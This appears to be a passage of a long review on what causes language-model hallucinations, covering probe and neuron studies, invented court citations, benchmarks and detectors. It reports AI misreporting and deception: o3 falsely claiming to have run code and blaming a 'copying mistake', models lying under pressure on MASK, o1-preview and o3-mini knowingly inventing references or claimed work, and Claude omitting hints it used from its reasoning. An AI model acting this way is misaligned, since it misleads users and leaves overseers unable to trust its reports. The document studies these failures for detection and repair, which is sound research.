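A probe may miss errors about familiar subjects because the model produces them in much the same way as correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". That association could lead a model to wrongly write that Obama was born there. But when a model invents a birthplace for an obscure person, such as Brenda Johnston, its answer has little to do with the name.

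To sort the model's errors, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Of the 8,787 errors that Llama 3 8B made on their questions, 16% were associated. The share was about 1% for the least popular subjects and about 29% for the most popular, by my calculation from the published percentages.

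| Llama 3 8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of probes on internal states | 0.58–0.69 | 0.91–0.93 |
| AUROC of the answer's probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Declined after training to decline errors of the same type | 33% | 82% |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. The training experiment supports this. After learning to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, the model also declined 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it could hardly tell these two groups apart.

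The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary. It is an average, so many correct answers probably fall below it too, and some "unassociated" errors may draw on the subject as much as those answers do. The sorting also guarantees that associated errors resemble correct answers in their use of attention, as the researchers acknowledge. But the resemblance extended to activations they had not used for sorting. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports similar results from controlled experiments, in which errors based on misleading correlations were often confident, went undetected by probes and persisted in larger models.

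### The right answer inside a wrong one

Researchers can sometimes find the correct answer in a model's activations even when the model gives a wrong one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such failed recall in eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They converted activations in the middle layers into word scores and checked whether the first token of the correct answer scored higher than those of up to eight decoys of the same kind, such as other cities.

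By this test, the correct answer was readable in 23% to 42% of failures. Two other ways of reading the activations gave 33% to 43% and 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for a control trained on random labels. But the three methods often picked out different questions, and agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. The apparent frequency of failed recall therefore depends on the method.

Ruscio and Thompson then raised the final support for the correct token to the level typical of the model's successful answers. This put the token first in 83% to 92% of failures, while random changes of the same size almost never did. The result doesn't prove that the models had the facts, because a strong enough push towards any word can make a model write it, whatever the model has stored. Failures with a readable answer were somewhat harder to correct than similar failures without one. When the models generated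 answers, the whole answer was correct only 31% to 38% of the time.

Their more informative experiment used questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. They copied the residual stream from the correctly answered version into the other before the last quarter of the layers. This corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied activations came from a different question. So the copied information was specific to the fact, and the model had produced it from its own weights under another prompt. This is a mechanical counterpart of what Kim and colleagues call a semantic illusion, although the experiment used only 18 to 45 pairs of prompts per model.

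The paper also corrects an earlier version, which reported a split between model families because of an error in extracting the final activations.

### Stored knowledge against the source

A model can also make errors when answering from accurate supplied text. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied such errors in Llama models. They focused on "copying heads", which are attention heads that carry information forward from earlier tokens, and "knowledge" layers, which are late feed-forward layers whose activity correlates with hallucination.

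The researchers gave each attention head a source score, which measures how closely the words it attends to in the document match the word the model is writing. They gave each feed-forward layer a knowledge score, which measures how much the layer changes the prediction of the next word. In Llama 2 7B, hallucinated responses had lower source scores for 1,006 of 1,024 heads and higher knowledge scores in the later layers. Further analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the right passage but the model lost the information while writing.

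These findings are correlations, so a difference in nearly every head could also reflect something general about the responses, such as the kind of task. The word "knowledge" is also an interpretation, since a late layer can change a prediction without adding a fact.

The researchers did carry out interventions. Adding noise to the copying heads or amplifying the knowledge layers made truthful responses less probable, and the same changes to other components had much smaller effects. This shows that the components matter for truthful answers, but not that an imbalance between them caused the original errors. A repair method called AARF comes closer. Whenever a combined score signals a likely hallucination, it strengthens the copying heads and weakens the knowledge layers:

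hallucination score = α × knowledge scores − β × source scores

GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful. When used as a detector, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82 on RAGTruth, depending on the model, two to four points above the best competing method. But RAGTruth can count true additions as hallucinations, so a model that draws on stored knowledge may still be correct.

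### Neurons linked to hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that predict hallucination. They sampled ten answers per TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model wrote the answer, then trained a probe that could use only a few neurons.

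The probes used fewer than one in a thousand of each model's neurons. Across six models with 4 to 70 billion weights, they classified 70% to 84% of new TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for probes using the same number of random neurons. They usually also worked on biomedical questions and questions about invented things, but the probe for Llama 3.1 8B detected invented things only 43% of the time, less often than random neurons did. The probes also worked on the models' base versions, which suggests that the pattern exists before post-training.

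When the researchers amplified these neurons, the models became more compliant. They more often accepted a false premise (such as cats having feathers), followed a misleading text, dropped a correct answer when the user objected, or obeyed a harmful request. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a tendency to comply with the user at the expense of truth. Compliance did not rise smoothly in every model, and the researchers found that suppressing the neurons was not an adequate remedy on its own.

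Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection worked again, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97 across models and datasets. But the search did not single out a distinct set of neurons. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with others that the probe had not selected, retraining on resampled data often selected different neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three datasets.

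Switching the neurons off slightly lowered accuracy, from 49.6% to 47.2% for Gemma on TriviaQA and from 48.6% to 47.7% for the medical model on biomedical questions. If the neurons caused false answers, accuracy should have risen. Cavus and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role. Ordinary damage to the network would explain the drop at least as well, and the researchers say they did not rule this out.

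### What a probe may be detecting

Both neuron studies compared questions that a model always gets right with questions it always gets wrong. A probe trained this way may simply detect obscure subjects, as may Simhi and colleagues' classifiers. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that predicts wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, but it also responds to news reports that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The feature is useful as a warning, but it seems to represent missing information in general rather than which answers are false.

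Other probes have learned even less relevant patterns. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes an earlier "truth" probe whose accuracy dropped to chance when researchers negated the test sentences. It had apparently learned to recognise true sentences without a negation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that truth and lie probes often fail when an instruction makes the model play a character who states falsehoods. Before relying on a probe, developers should therefore test it on new subjects and sentence forms, and on wrong answers about both famous and obscure people.

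### Three types and their support

These studies suggest three internal types of hallucination:

| Type | What goes wrong | Support from interventions | Support from correlation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| False familiarity | The model recognises the subject, lacks the fact and answers anyway | Changes to Claude's "known" features, at unusually high strength | The same features are weakly active in the natural Karpathy error |
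| Failed recall | The model can produce the fact, but another answer wins | Activations copied from a successful prompt correct the failing one | The correct answer is readable in the middle layers |
| Stored knowledge overriding the source | Late layers outweigh the information from the document | Changes to copying heads and late layers affect truthful answers | Source and knowledge scores differ between truthful and hallucinated responses |

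Failed recall has the most direct support, because the correction comes from the model's own successful answer to the same question. The main evidence missing for false familiarity is a demonstration at normal activation values. The third type needs a test showing that the original error disappears when researchers restore the lost information from the document.

The types can also overlap. If a model says that Obama was born in Chicago, it may not have stored his birthplace and may answer because his name is familiar. Or it may have stored "Honolulu" but favoured "Chicago" because it associates him more strongly with that city. The answer is the same in both cases, and a probe for recall would respond to both.

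It is uncertain how far these findings apply to current commercial models. Outsiders can't examine the activations of closed models, and most of the experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Results can vary greatly with model size. When Ruscio and Thompson repeated their main correction on five Qwen3 models, it recovered the first token in 47% of failures in the smallest model and 85% in the largest.

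Reasoning models are a further difficulty because Cheang and colleagues did not study them, and several of the other experiments measure only the model's state just before the first word of a short answer. A reasoning model may write pages of intermediate text after that point, and in that text it can recall a missing fact, drop a correct one or reason its way to a guess.

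## One visible error, several possible causes

Invented precedents in court filings, models' false claims to have run code, and mistakes in medical reasoning are all well-documented errors, and they show how little we can tell about the cause of a false answer from the answer itself.

### Invented court cases

In 2023, two New York lawyers cited at least six nonexistent court decisions in a brief filed in a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 ruling, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, records that ChatGPT had made them up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT for cases supporting the client's argument, and then for more. When asked whether one of these cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, ChatGPT said it was.

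The lawyers later gave the court purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Castel called the legal analysis in "Varghese" gibberish, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. "Varghese" cited other invented cases, as well as real ones that did not support its points.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such rulings, sorts errors by what a court can see. The main categories are fabricated material, false quotes and misrepresented material, with subcategories such as case law and exhibits. The Avianca filing, written with one chatbot, contained all three types, and its entry lists ten fabrications, one false quote and seven misrepresentations. The ten fabrications probably include cases cited inside the six fake opinions.

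According to Vaquill, a legal software company, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. It had listed 1,455 cases in May. The count covers rulings in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated content, so it also depends on how often judges and opponents check citations. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people responsible most often used chatbots, but some entries name no tool. An invented citation doesn't prove that a machine invented it. In one Australian appeal, the court found that the cited authorities were fictitious and said only that an AI program had "perhaps" helped.

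Several causes could explain "Varghese". The training text may have contained no decision on the exact point, or ChatGPT may have failed to recall one that it did contain. The request also assumed that supporting cases existed, and post-training may have trained ChatGPT to supply them rather than reply that there were none. An outsider could test the effect of the request's wording by asking the same legal question neutrally, but only OpenAI could search the training text or compare the model before and after post-training. Naboulsi's experiment on invented citations comes closest to such a comparison, but it did not establish the role of rewards.

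The misrepresented cases need a different test. If a model describes a real decision wrongly from memory but correctly once the full text is in the prompt, it probably lacked the knowledge or recalled it poorly. If it still gets the decision wrong, it is misreading the text.

Search tools add another possible cause. In 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in England, and two judges called the explanation for it "unsatisfactory". The Guardian, quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. The AI may have invented the case, or it may have repeated a web page that contained the error. An investigator could tell which happened from a record of the pages retrieved, but not from the citation alone.

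### Work that the model did not do

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 shortly before its release and published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model had no tool for running code, but it often wrote that it had run code. In one conversation, it wrote that it had done a calculation on a laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it gave a large number and wrote that the number had passed tests for being prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake.

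In Xu and colleagues' scheme, the laptop is a fabricated entity and the prime test is a fictional attribution. These labels are accurate, but a reader can't check the model's claims in an encyclopedia. They would need a log of the model's actions, which would show that no code ran.

Transluce proposed several causes, and each suggests a test:

| Proposed cause | What a tester could change |
|---|---|
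| The model imitates text in which people describe running code | Put the same questions to the base model |
| Training rewards correct final answers and gives no credit for admitting a limit | Train a copy that also earns credit for saying it cannot run code |
| The model practised with a code tool but now has none | Give it the tool and compare |
| The model goes along with what the user assumes | Ask neutrally instead of asking what the code printed |
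| The system deletes the model's private reasoning between turns | Keep the reasoning in the conversation |

The last cause is specific to reasoning models. When o3 answers a follow-up question about how it found a number, it no longer has access to the reasoning that produced the number. It can either report that it has no record or write a plausible account of what it might have done.

Transluce compared OpenAI's models and found that the reasoning series made false claims about using code more often than the GPT series did. This suggests that something in how OpenAI trains or runs reasoning models is responsible, but the two series differ in too many ways to identify what it is. The decisive tests require retraining o3 or restoring its hidden reasoning, and outsiders can't do either.

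OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains a model to report when it broke an instruction or took an unintended shortcut, even if the final output looks correct. This could work well for false claims about actions, because the conversation often shows that no tool ran. It would probably help less with an invented precedent if the model has no information that the case is invented.

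### Honest errors and knowing falsehoods

o3's story about the laptop would be a lie if a person told it. A language model can produce the same words in two ways, however. It may have no better information, or it may have the correct information and state a falsehood because an instruction or a reward favours it. Researchers call the latter lying or deception. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious, only on what information it could use and why the output departed from it.

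*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's answers under different conditions. Neutral questions establish what the model normally answers, which the researchers treat as its belief. Another prompt then gives it a reason to say something else, for instance by having it write for an organisation's press office. Accuracy means that the belief matches the facts, and honesty means that the statement matches the belief. Suppose that a factory fire happened in March:

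| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief | Honest statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | yes | yes |
| March | May | yes | no |
| May | May | no | yes |
| May | March | no | no |

A reader who sees only the answer "May" can't tell whether it is a lie or an honest error. On this benchmark, larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and leading models often lied under pressure.

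The comparison has a weakness. The prompts that produced HK+ errors also turned correct answers into wrong ones, but gave the model no obvious reason to deceive. A changed answer therefore shows that the correct information was available, but not that the falsehood served a purpose. A good control would be an equally distracting prompt that gives the model nothing to gain from the falsehood. If the error appears only when it would help the model, deception becomes the better explanation.

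Written reasoning can provide more direct evidence. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, describes using another model to monitor the reasoning of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. In a small share of responses, o1-preview made up information, typically references it couldn't look up, and its reasoning contained signs that it was doing so. Halstead and Westover report that o3-mini, a smaller model, sometimes claimed to have completed requests that were beyond its abilities. They point out that without visible reasoning it can be unclear whether such a claim comes from hallucination, a bias towards pleasing the user or deliberate deception. They found that o3-mini's reasoning frequently revealed an intention to deceive.

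If a model's reasoning contains a plan to invent a reference, that is strong evidence of deception, but the absence of such a plan proves little. In April 2025, Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention what influences their answers. The researchers put hints in questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Reasoning that shows no sign of deception may therefore have left out what influenced the answer. Even when the reasoning contains such a plan, a tester should check whether the plan affected the answer by deleting or changing it and generating the answer again.

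The version of ChatGPT that invented the "Varghese" case wrote no separate reasoning, and its assurance that the case was real doesn't reveal what caused the error. A model could give that assurance to protect an earlier falsehood or because it had no way to distinguish the invented case from a real one. Probes of the model's activations might help, but they can't yet detect lies reliably.

### The physicians' diagnosis

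In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tried to assign causes to models' medical errors. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who ran the rephrasing tests.) They found that general-purpose models usually outperformed models trained specially on medical text, and that asking a model to reason step by step often reduced its errors. Physicians examined the remaining errors and attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, not to missing knowledge.

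If this is right, adding more medical text to the training data would not fix most of the remaining errors. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning fits the physicians' explanation but doesn't confirm it, because writing out intermediate steps can also help a model recall a fact. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of the field, advises caution because the figure comes from one study and one dataset.

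The label "temporal reasoning failure" may describe a wrong answer without identifying its cause. HLTH (2026), a health-industry network, discusses a patient with a persistent cough who took enalapril, a blood-pressure drug well known for causing coughs. Several models attributed the cough to the drug, although the cough had started first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output even stated that the cough began before the first dose but didn't use this fact in its conclusion, so the error wasn't due to a missing date. A physician quoted there suggests three possible causes: faulty temporal reasoning, a strong association in the training text between dry coughs and this class of drug, and fine-tuning that rewards decisive answers.

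A simple test is to keep all the dates but replace enalapril with a drug that doesn't cause coughs. If the model then gets the order right, it can handle the dates, and the association between enalapril and coughs probably caused the original error. If it still attributes the cough to the drug, it has a more general difficulty with time or causation. A physician reading only the original answer would see a temporal error in both cases.

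Two of the medical study's examples could also have more than one cause. In one, a patient's notes record a severe penicillin allergy and the model prescribes amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin. The study classifies this error by its visible conflict with the input. The model may have overlooked the note, or it may have failed to connect amoxicillin with penicillin. Asking it separately whether amoxicillin is a penicillin would help to distinguish these causes. The study classifies another error, "CHF [congestive heart failure] is primarily caused by lung infections", as a reasoning hallucination, but it could equally be a false fact that the model learned from its training text.

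Annotators found it hard to agree even on the visible types of error. In an earlier version of the study, seven annotators with medical training assessed answers about 20 published hospital cases. Their agreement, measured as the number of labels two annotators shared divided by the number of labels either of them used, averaged only 0.27 for the type of error and 0.35 for the level of risk. In one timeline by GPT-4o, one annotator objected to a missing stomach operation, another to the treatment of two earlier visits, and a third to findings placed at the wrong time. Annotators are unlikely to agree more often on the unseen cause of such an error, unless they have a much simpler set of causes to choose from.

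The researchers also surveyed people who use these models. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought they could harm patients. In the earlier version, only 37 people had encountered them, which doesn't match the later figure, and only 23 of the 75 respondents were physicians. Most of the others were researchers or data scientists. The causes respondents chose most often were insufficient training data and biased training data, with 31 mentions each. The physicians who audited the errors mostly blamed reasoning. The two groups judged different material, and neither tested its explanation by changing a model or its input.

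In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, two physicians similarly sorted wrong diagnoses into categories such as missing knowledge, ignored clues and poor reasoning. Such judgements help testers decide which tests to run first. For example, if a model ignored a clue in the record, a tester can make the clue more prominent and ask again.

A model's reasoning text can further narrow down the cause of an error. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn written requirements into software diagrams. An element can be missing from a diagram because the model misread a requirement, reasoned badly, or reasoned well but failed to copy the result into the diagram's code. Mismatches between the reasoning and the code were the most common type of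 error in DeepSeek-R1. Misread requirements were the most common in the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the study covered only 20 of its traces. Two diagrams missing the same element could therefore need different fixes.

The researchers also tested repairs on three other models. Instructions meant to reduce misreading and bad reasoning raised the average quality score by four percentage points, and an extra check of the code gave no consistent further benefit.

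### One gap in knowledge, several visible types

A single cause can also produce errors that look unrelated. Suppose a model never learned when the Production Guild of Great Britain was founded. If a user asks for the year, the model may give the wrong one. If the user asks for a reference, it may invent a book on the guild's history and name a publisher. If the user asks for an article with a timeline, it may contradict itself by guessing one year in the text and another in the timeline. An annotator would record three types of error, but supplying the correct year and a real source could fix them all.

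*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* provides evidence of this. Researchers ran a model on the same 213 prescriptions with and without information from the drugs' package inserts. Reviewers found 42 hallucinations without the information and 10 with it. Adding it removed the error from 33 prescriptions and introduced one in another.

| Visible type | Without the inserts | With the inserts |
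|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong dose or false indication | 26 | 2 |

Lack of access to the right information was therefore a cause of several visible types of error. The experiment can't show whether the model had never learned the information or had failed to use it. The inserts also served as the standard for judging at least the interactions, so some improvement was to be expected. Interaction errors fell by only half, and most of those that remained involved prescriptions with more than two drugs. The researchers suggest that the model still extrapolated when the information on several drugs overlapped. If so, interaction errors had at least two causes.

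### Which links researchers have tested

In the table below, "tested" means researchers changed the proposed cause and the error changed with it. "Partly" means an experiment or the model's reasoning supports the link but leaves out an important step. "Untested" means the evidence consists of comparisons, matching text or expert judgement.

| Visible type | Candidate cause | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
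| Invented or wrongly attributed source | The model recognises a name but lacks the fact | Partly | Inhibiting "known" features made Claude decline, but only at unusual strength |
| Invented source | Post-training favours answers that look well supported | Partly | Naboulsi compared stages of training but did not change the reward |
| Invented source | The model knowingly makes it up | Partly | o1-preview's reasoning contained signs of this |
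| Misrepresented court case | Missing knowledge, or misreading of the decision | Untested | Court rulings record the error but not its origin |
| Wrong fact | New facts in fine-tuning interfere with older ones | Tested | Kaplan and colleagues trained with and without the new facts |
| Wrong fact | The model fails to recall a fact it can produce | Tested | Activations from a successful prompt corrected the answer in small models |
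| Wrong fact | The training text contains the falsehood | Untested | HALoGEN found matching text but did not retrain without it |
| Wrong dose, false indication or invented drug interaction | The model lacks access to the right information | Tested | Package inserts cut hallucinations from 42 to 10 |
| Contradiction of a supplied text | Stored knowledge outweighs the text | Partly | Changes to the suspected components affected truthful answers |
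| Wrong order of medical events | Faulty temporal reasoning | Untested | Physicians judged the answers |
| False claim of a completed action | Rewards in training, or deleted reasoning | Untested | Transluce compared different series of models |

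## Using the types in benchmarks, detectors and interfaces

Developers and researchers use the types of hallucination in benchmarks, which compare models, and in detectors, which flag suspect answers. The types can also guide the design of interfaces that help readers notice errors. Sorting hallucinations by type takes extra work and introduces mistakes, so it is worth doing only if it works better than a simpler alternative, such as a single error rate, a yes-or-no detector or the same warning under every answer.

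### Two models with the same error rate

Suppose that two models each answer 500 questions about documents in the prompt and 500 from memory, and that each makes 120 errors:

| Questions | Error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Contradicts the document | 15 | 60 |
| Memory | Invents a source | 60 | 15 |
| Memory | Gives a wrong fact that changes when asked again | 35 | 10 |
| Memory | Gives a wrong fact that stays the same | 10 | 35 |
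| All | | 120 | 120 |

A and B both have an error rate of 12%. A is wrong on 3% of the document questions and 21% of the questions answered from memory, while B is wrong on 12% of each. The totals are equal only because the test had the same number of questions of each kind. An insurance office that asks nine document questions for every question from memory should expect an error rate of about 4.8% from A and 12% from B. With the proportions reversed, A's rate would be 19.2%.

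Separate scores help this buyer, who knows what the model will be used for. But the benefit shrinks as the types become finer. If an evaluator divided A's 120 errors among the 22 fine types in HalluTruthQA-4K, each type would average five or six errors, and chance alone can easily change counts that small by two or three.

*Behold Mythos!* reports a case in which a model's top overall ranking hid a much lower one on hallucination. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on the AA-Omniscience Index, which combines factual recall with a model's tendency to invent facts. It also came first on recall, but 15th on the "non-hallucination rate", which depends on how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining.

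A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose one model knows 80 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 20 wrongly, while a second knows 40, gets 30 wrong and declines to answer 30. The first makes fewer errors, but it answers wrongly every time it doesn't know the answer. The second does so only half the time, which would make it the safer choice for questions that neither model is likely to be able to answer.

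### What developers measure separately

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, already separate some types of hallucination. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has separate tests for factual hallucinations, factual hallucinations in several languages, false premises and "input hallucinations". The last covers prompts that refer to something the model does not have, such as a file the user forgot to attach. The card also includes the MASK test of honesty under pressure.

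According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating in 93.8% of the prompts with missing context, but in only 84.8% of those requiring a capability it lacked. Its honesty rate on false premises was 80.0%. The capability errors resemble o3's claims to have run code, and a developer would probably fix them differently from errors about a missing file. A single average would not show which of the two needs more work. The lower capability score may partly reflect harder prompts, though, so these scores are more useful for comparing models on the same test than for ranking the types.

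Anthropic has released stronger models since then. The latest one that Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026.

Other developers divide errors differently. OpenAI's SimpleQA results separate wrong answers from unanswered questions, and Google's FACTS leaderboard keeps closed-book questions apart from its other tests.

### A measure of epistemic honesty

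Some questions are ones that a model should usually not answer flatly. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, collected 3,000 of them, with 750 in each of four categories:

| Category | What the question asks for | Responses that were flat and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entity | A detail of a person, place, work or concept that does not exist | none possible |
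| Post-cutoff event | An event later than the model's training data | 4.8% |
| Hyper-niche true | A real but obscure fact | 23.6% |
| Context-conditioned | A value that the researchers removed from the supplied document | none possible |

A program sorts each response into one of four groups: declined, hedged, flat and correct, or flat and wrong. In a separate turn, the model states its confidence from 0 to 100. The overall score is the Epistemic Honesty Quotient:

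EHQ = 0.30R + 0.45(1 − W) + 0.25C

R is the share of responses that decline or hedge, and W is the share that give a wrong answer without hedging. C is one minus the calibration error of the unhedged answers. The researchers calculate that error by grouping these answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of answers. If a model states 90% confidence in 100 answers and gets 60 right, that band has a gap of 30 percentage points.

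In August 2026, 14 models scored between 0.31 (GPT-4o mini) and 0.81 (Claude 5 Sonnet) with reasoning switched off. Models with similar totals could still differ greatly. Claude 4.5 Haiku came second with 0.80 and declined or hedged on 86% of questions, compared with 74% for Sonnet. But Sonnet's confidence was a much better guide to whether its unhedged answers were right (C was 0.86 for Sonnet and 0.58 for Haiku).

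The models' rankings also differ by category. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on fabricated entities and first on the document questions, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on fabricated entities and eleventh on the document questions. Scores on the three categories that test a model's own knowledge had correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 with one another and −0.21 to 0.02 with scores on the document questions. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but these results are a good reason to test document questions separately. The case for reporting the other three categories separately is weaker, since a model that does well on one usually does well on the others.

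Şenol and colleagues checked whether the models were refusing all questions about documents. They restored the missing value in 259 documents and asked again, and the models answered correctly 99.2% of the time. In 95.8% of the pairs, a model declined to answer when the value was missing and reported it when it was there. The other three categories had no such check, so a model could do well on them by refusing almost everything.

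The weights even encourage this. An unhedged, correct answer reduces R, so, calibration aside, it earns 0.45 points while declining earns 0.75. A model that knows an obscure fact therefore scores higher by declining to answer. Accuracy tests have the opposite fault of encouraging guesses. Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics seem better than either because they reward a correct answer most. Şenol and colleagues publish the three parts of the score separately, so readers can compare those instead.

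The automatic labels are another weakness. Two people who sorted 560 responses into the four groups agreed closely (κ = 0.91), but the program agreed only modestly with the final human labels (κ = 0.41). It did better at separating flat answers from the rest (κ = 0.67). It often missed hedging and declining, but less often in Claude models than in others, which would bias the scores in Claude's favor. With the human labels, the same four Claude models still ranked in the top four, in a different order.

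### Answers that change in meaning

Semantic entropy, the detector that Farquhar and colleagues developed, looks for errors that change when a model answers the same question again. The software collects several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "May" and "It opened in May" form one group. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

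H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

H is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more groups. For ten answers, it can't exceed log 10, or about 2.3. A developer uses questions with known answers to choose a threshold, and the detector flags anything above it.

The example is again the invented Kellin Theatre, which opened in October. The last two columns assume that in the first three rows the user first saw the answer "May", that rephrasing the question gives the same mix of answers, and that no answer expresses doubt.

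| Ten answers | H | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May, 3 March, 2 August, 1 October | 1.28 | confabulation | semantic illusion |
| 4 May, 3 March, 3 August | 1.09 | confabulation | confabulation |
| 10 May | 0 | not a confabulation | confabulation |
| 10 October | 0 | correct | correct |

A threshold of 0.7 would catch the errors in the first two rows but miss the one in the third, which has the same entropy as the correct answer in the fourth. It is therefore reasonable to say that semantic entropy detects confabulations under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, which covers arbitrary errors. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, that claim holds for the second row but fails for the third. A developer who takes the definition from one paper and the detector from the other could badly overestimate what the detector finds.

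The method could catch at most 35 of A's 45 wrong facts in the first table of this section, and at most 10 of B's 45. Knowing the type therefore helps a developer decide whether the detector is worth generating several extra answers per question.

High entropy doesn't always mean an error, either. If a user asks for the name of a French city, ten correct answers could name ten different cities. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, therefore advise testing one isolated fact at a time. A long summary has to be split into atomic facts first, and each fact needs a new set of samples.

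They also describe a variant that groups answers by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. This could miss small but important differences. "The theatre opened in May" and "The theatre opened in March" share most of their words, so a loose grouping might put them together and hide the disagreement.

For errors that a model repeats with high confidence, Pesaranghader and Li suggest measuring calibration error. This can reveal that a model is overconfident in general. But if a model states 95% confidence in 100 answers and 25 are wrong, the calibration error doesn't indicate which 25. A detector for single answers would need other evidence, such as a document that contains the fact.

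### Detecting the visible type

HAD, the detector from Xu and colleagues, classifies errors by their visible type, marks the wrong words and suggests a correction. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 90,000 examples, mostly with errors that GPT-4o had inserted. On their own test set of 2,248 outputs, they report 89.1% accuracy at detecting whether an output contains an error and 83.1% at identifying its type. GPT-4o, with a few examples in the prompt, reached 63.1% and 40.3%.

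Half of the test set has no errors, so a program that always answers "no hallucination" would score 50%. The paper's breakdown by type implies a score lower than the reported 83.1%, because its rows add up to 1,714 correct labels, or 76%. Among the 1,124 outputs that contained an error, HAD named the right type for 744, or 66%.

Accuracy also varies widely between types. The F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that a detector finds with the share of its labels that are right, was 89.7 for structural incoherence, such as a repeated ingredient. For factual errors it was often much lower. The researchers then added a relevant passage from Wikipedia to the input:

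| Factual type | F1 without the passage | F1 with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall error | 35.9 | 37.8 |
| Factual inference error | 26.9 | 52.2 |
| Fabricated entity | 81.5 | 98.0 |
| Fictional attribution | 70.5 | 87.9 |

HAD often labelled the first two types as "no hallucination", which Xu and colleagues attribute to a lack of background knowledge. A single retrieved passage helped little with recall errors, perhaps because it often lacked the needed fact. The results by type show where retrieval is worth adding. An average over all the types would have hidden the weak result for recall errors, which include ordinary wrong facts.

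Xu and colleagues also trained a version that answers only yes or no, which allows a direct test of whether sorting improves detection. The first four rows below give accuracy on parts of HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and correct answers. Results on FactCHD, which covers factual questions, are F1 scores. Results on FaithBench, which covers summaries, are the average of the accuracy on correct outputs and the accuracy on incorrect ones.

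| Outside test | Version that names types | Yes-or-no version |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 86.7 | 92.4 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| HaluEval, general requests | 79.9 | 76.6 |
| FactCHD | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| FaithBench | 51.9 | 57.7 |

Neither version is clearly better. The yes-or-no version wins on three tests, the other wins on two, and they tie on dialogue. These results don't justify using fine types if a company only needs to block suspect answers. The types could still help someone correct an answer by suggesting what to check.

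HAD would also produce more false alarms in real use than the test suggests. According to the breakdown by type, it flags about 87% of outputs that contain an error and 14% of those that don't. If 100 of 1,000 answers contained an error, it would flag about 87 of them along with 123 correct answers, so most of its warnings would be wrong. It may also do worse on natural errors than on planted ones, and it can mark only one wrong passage per output.

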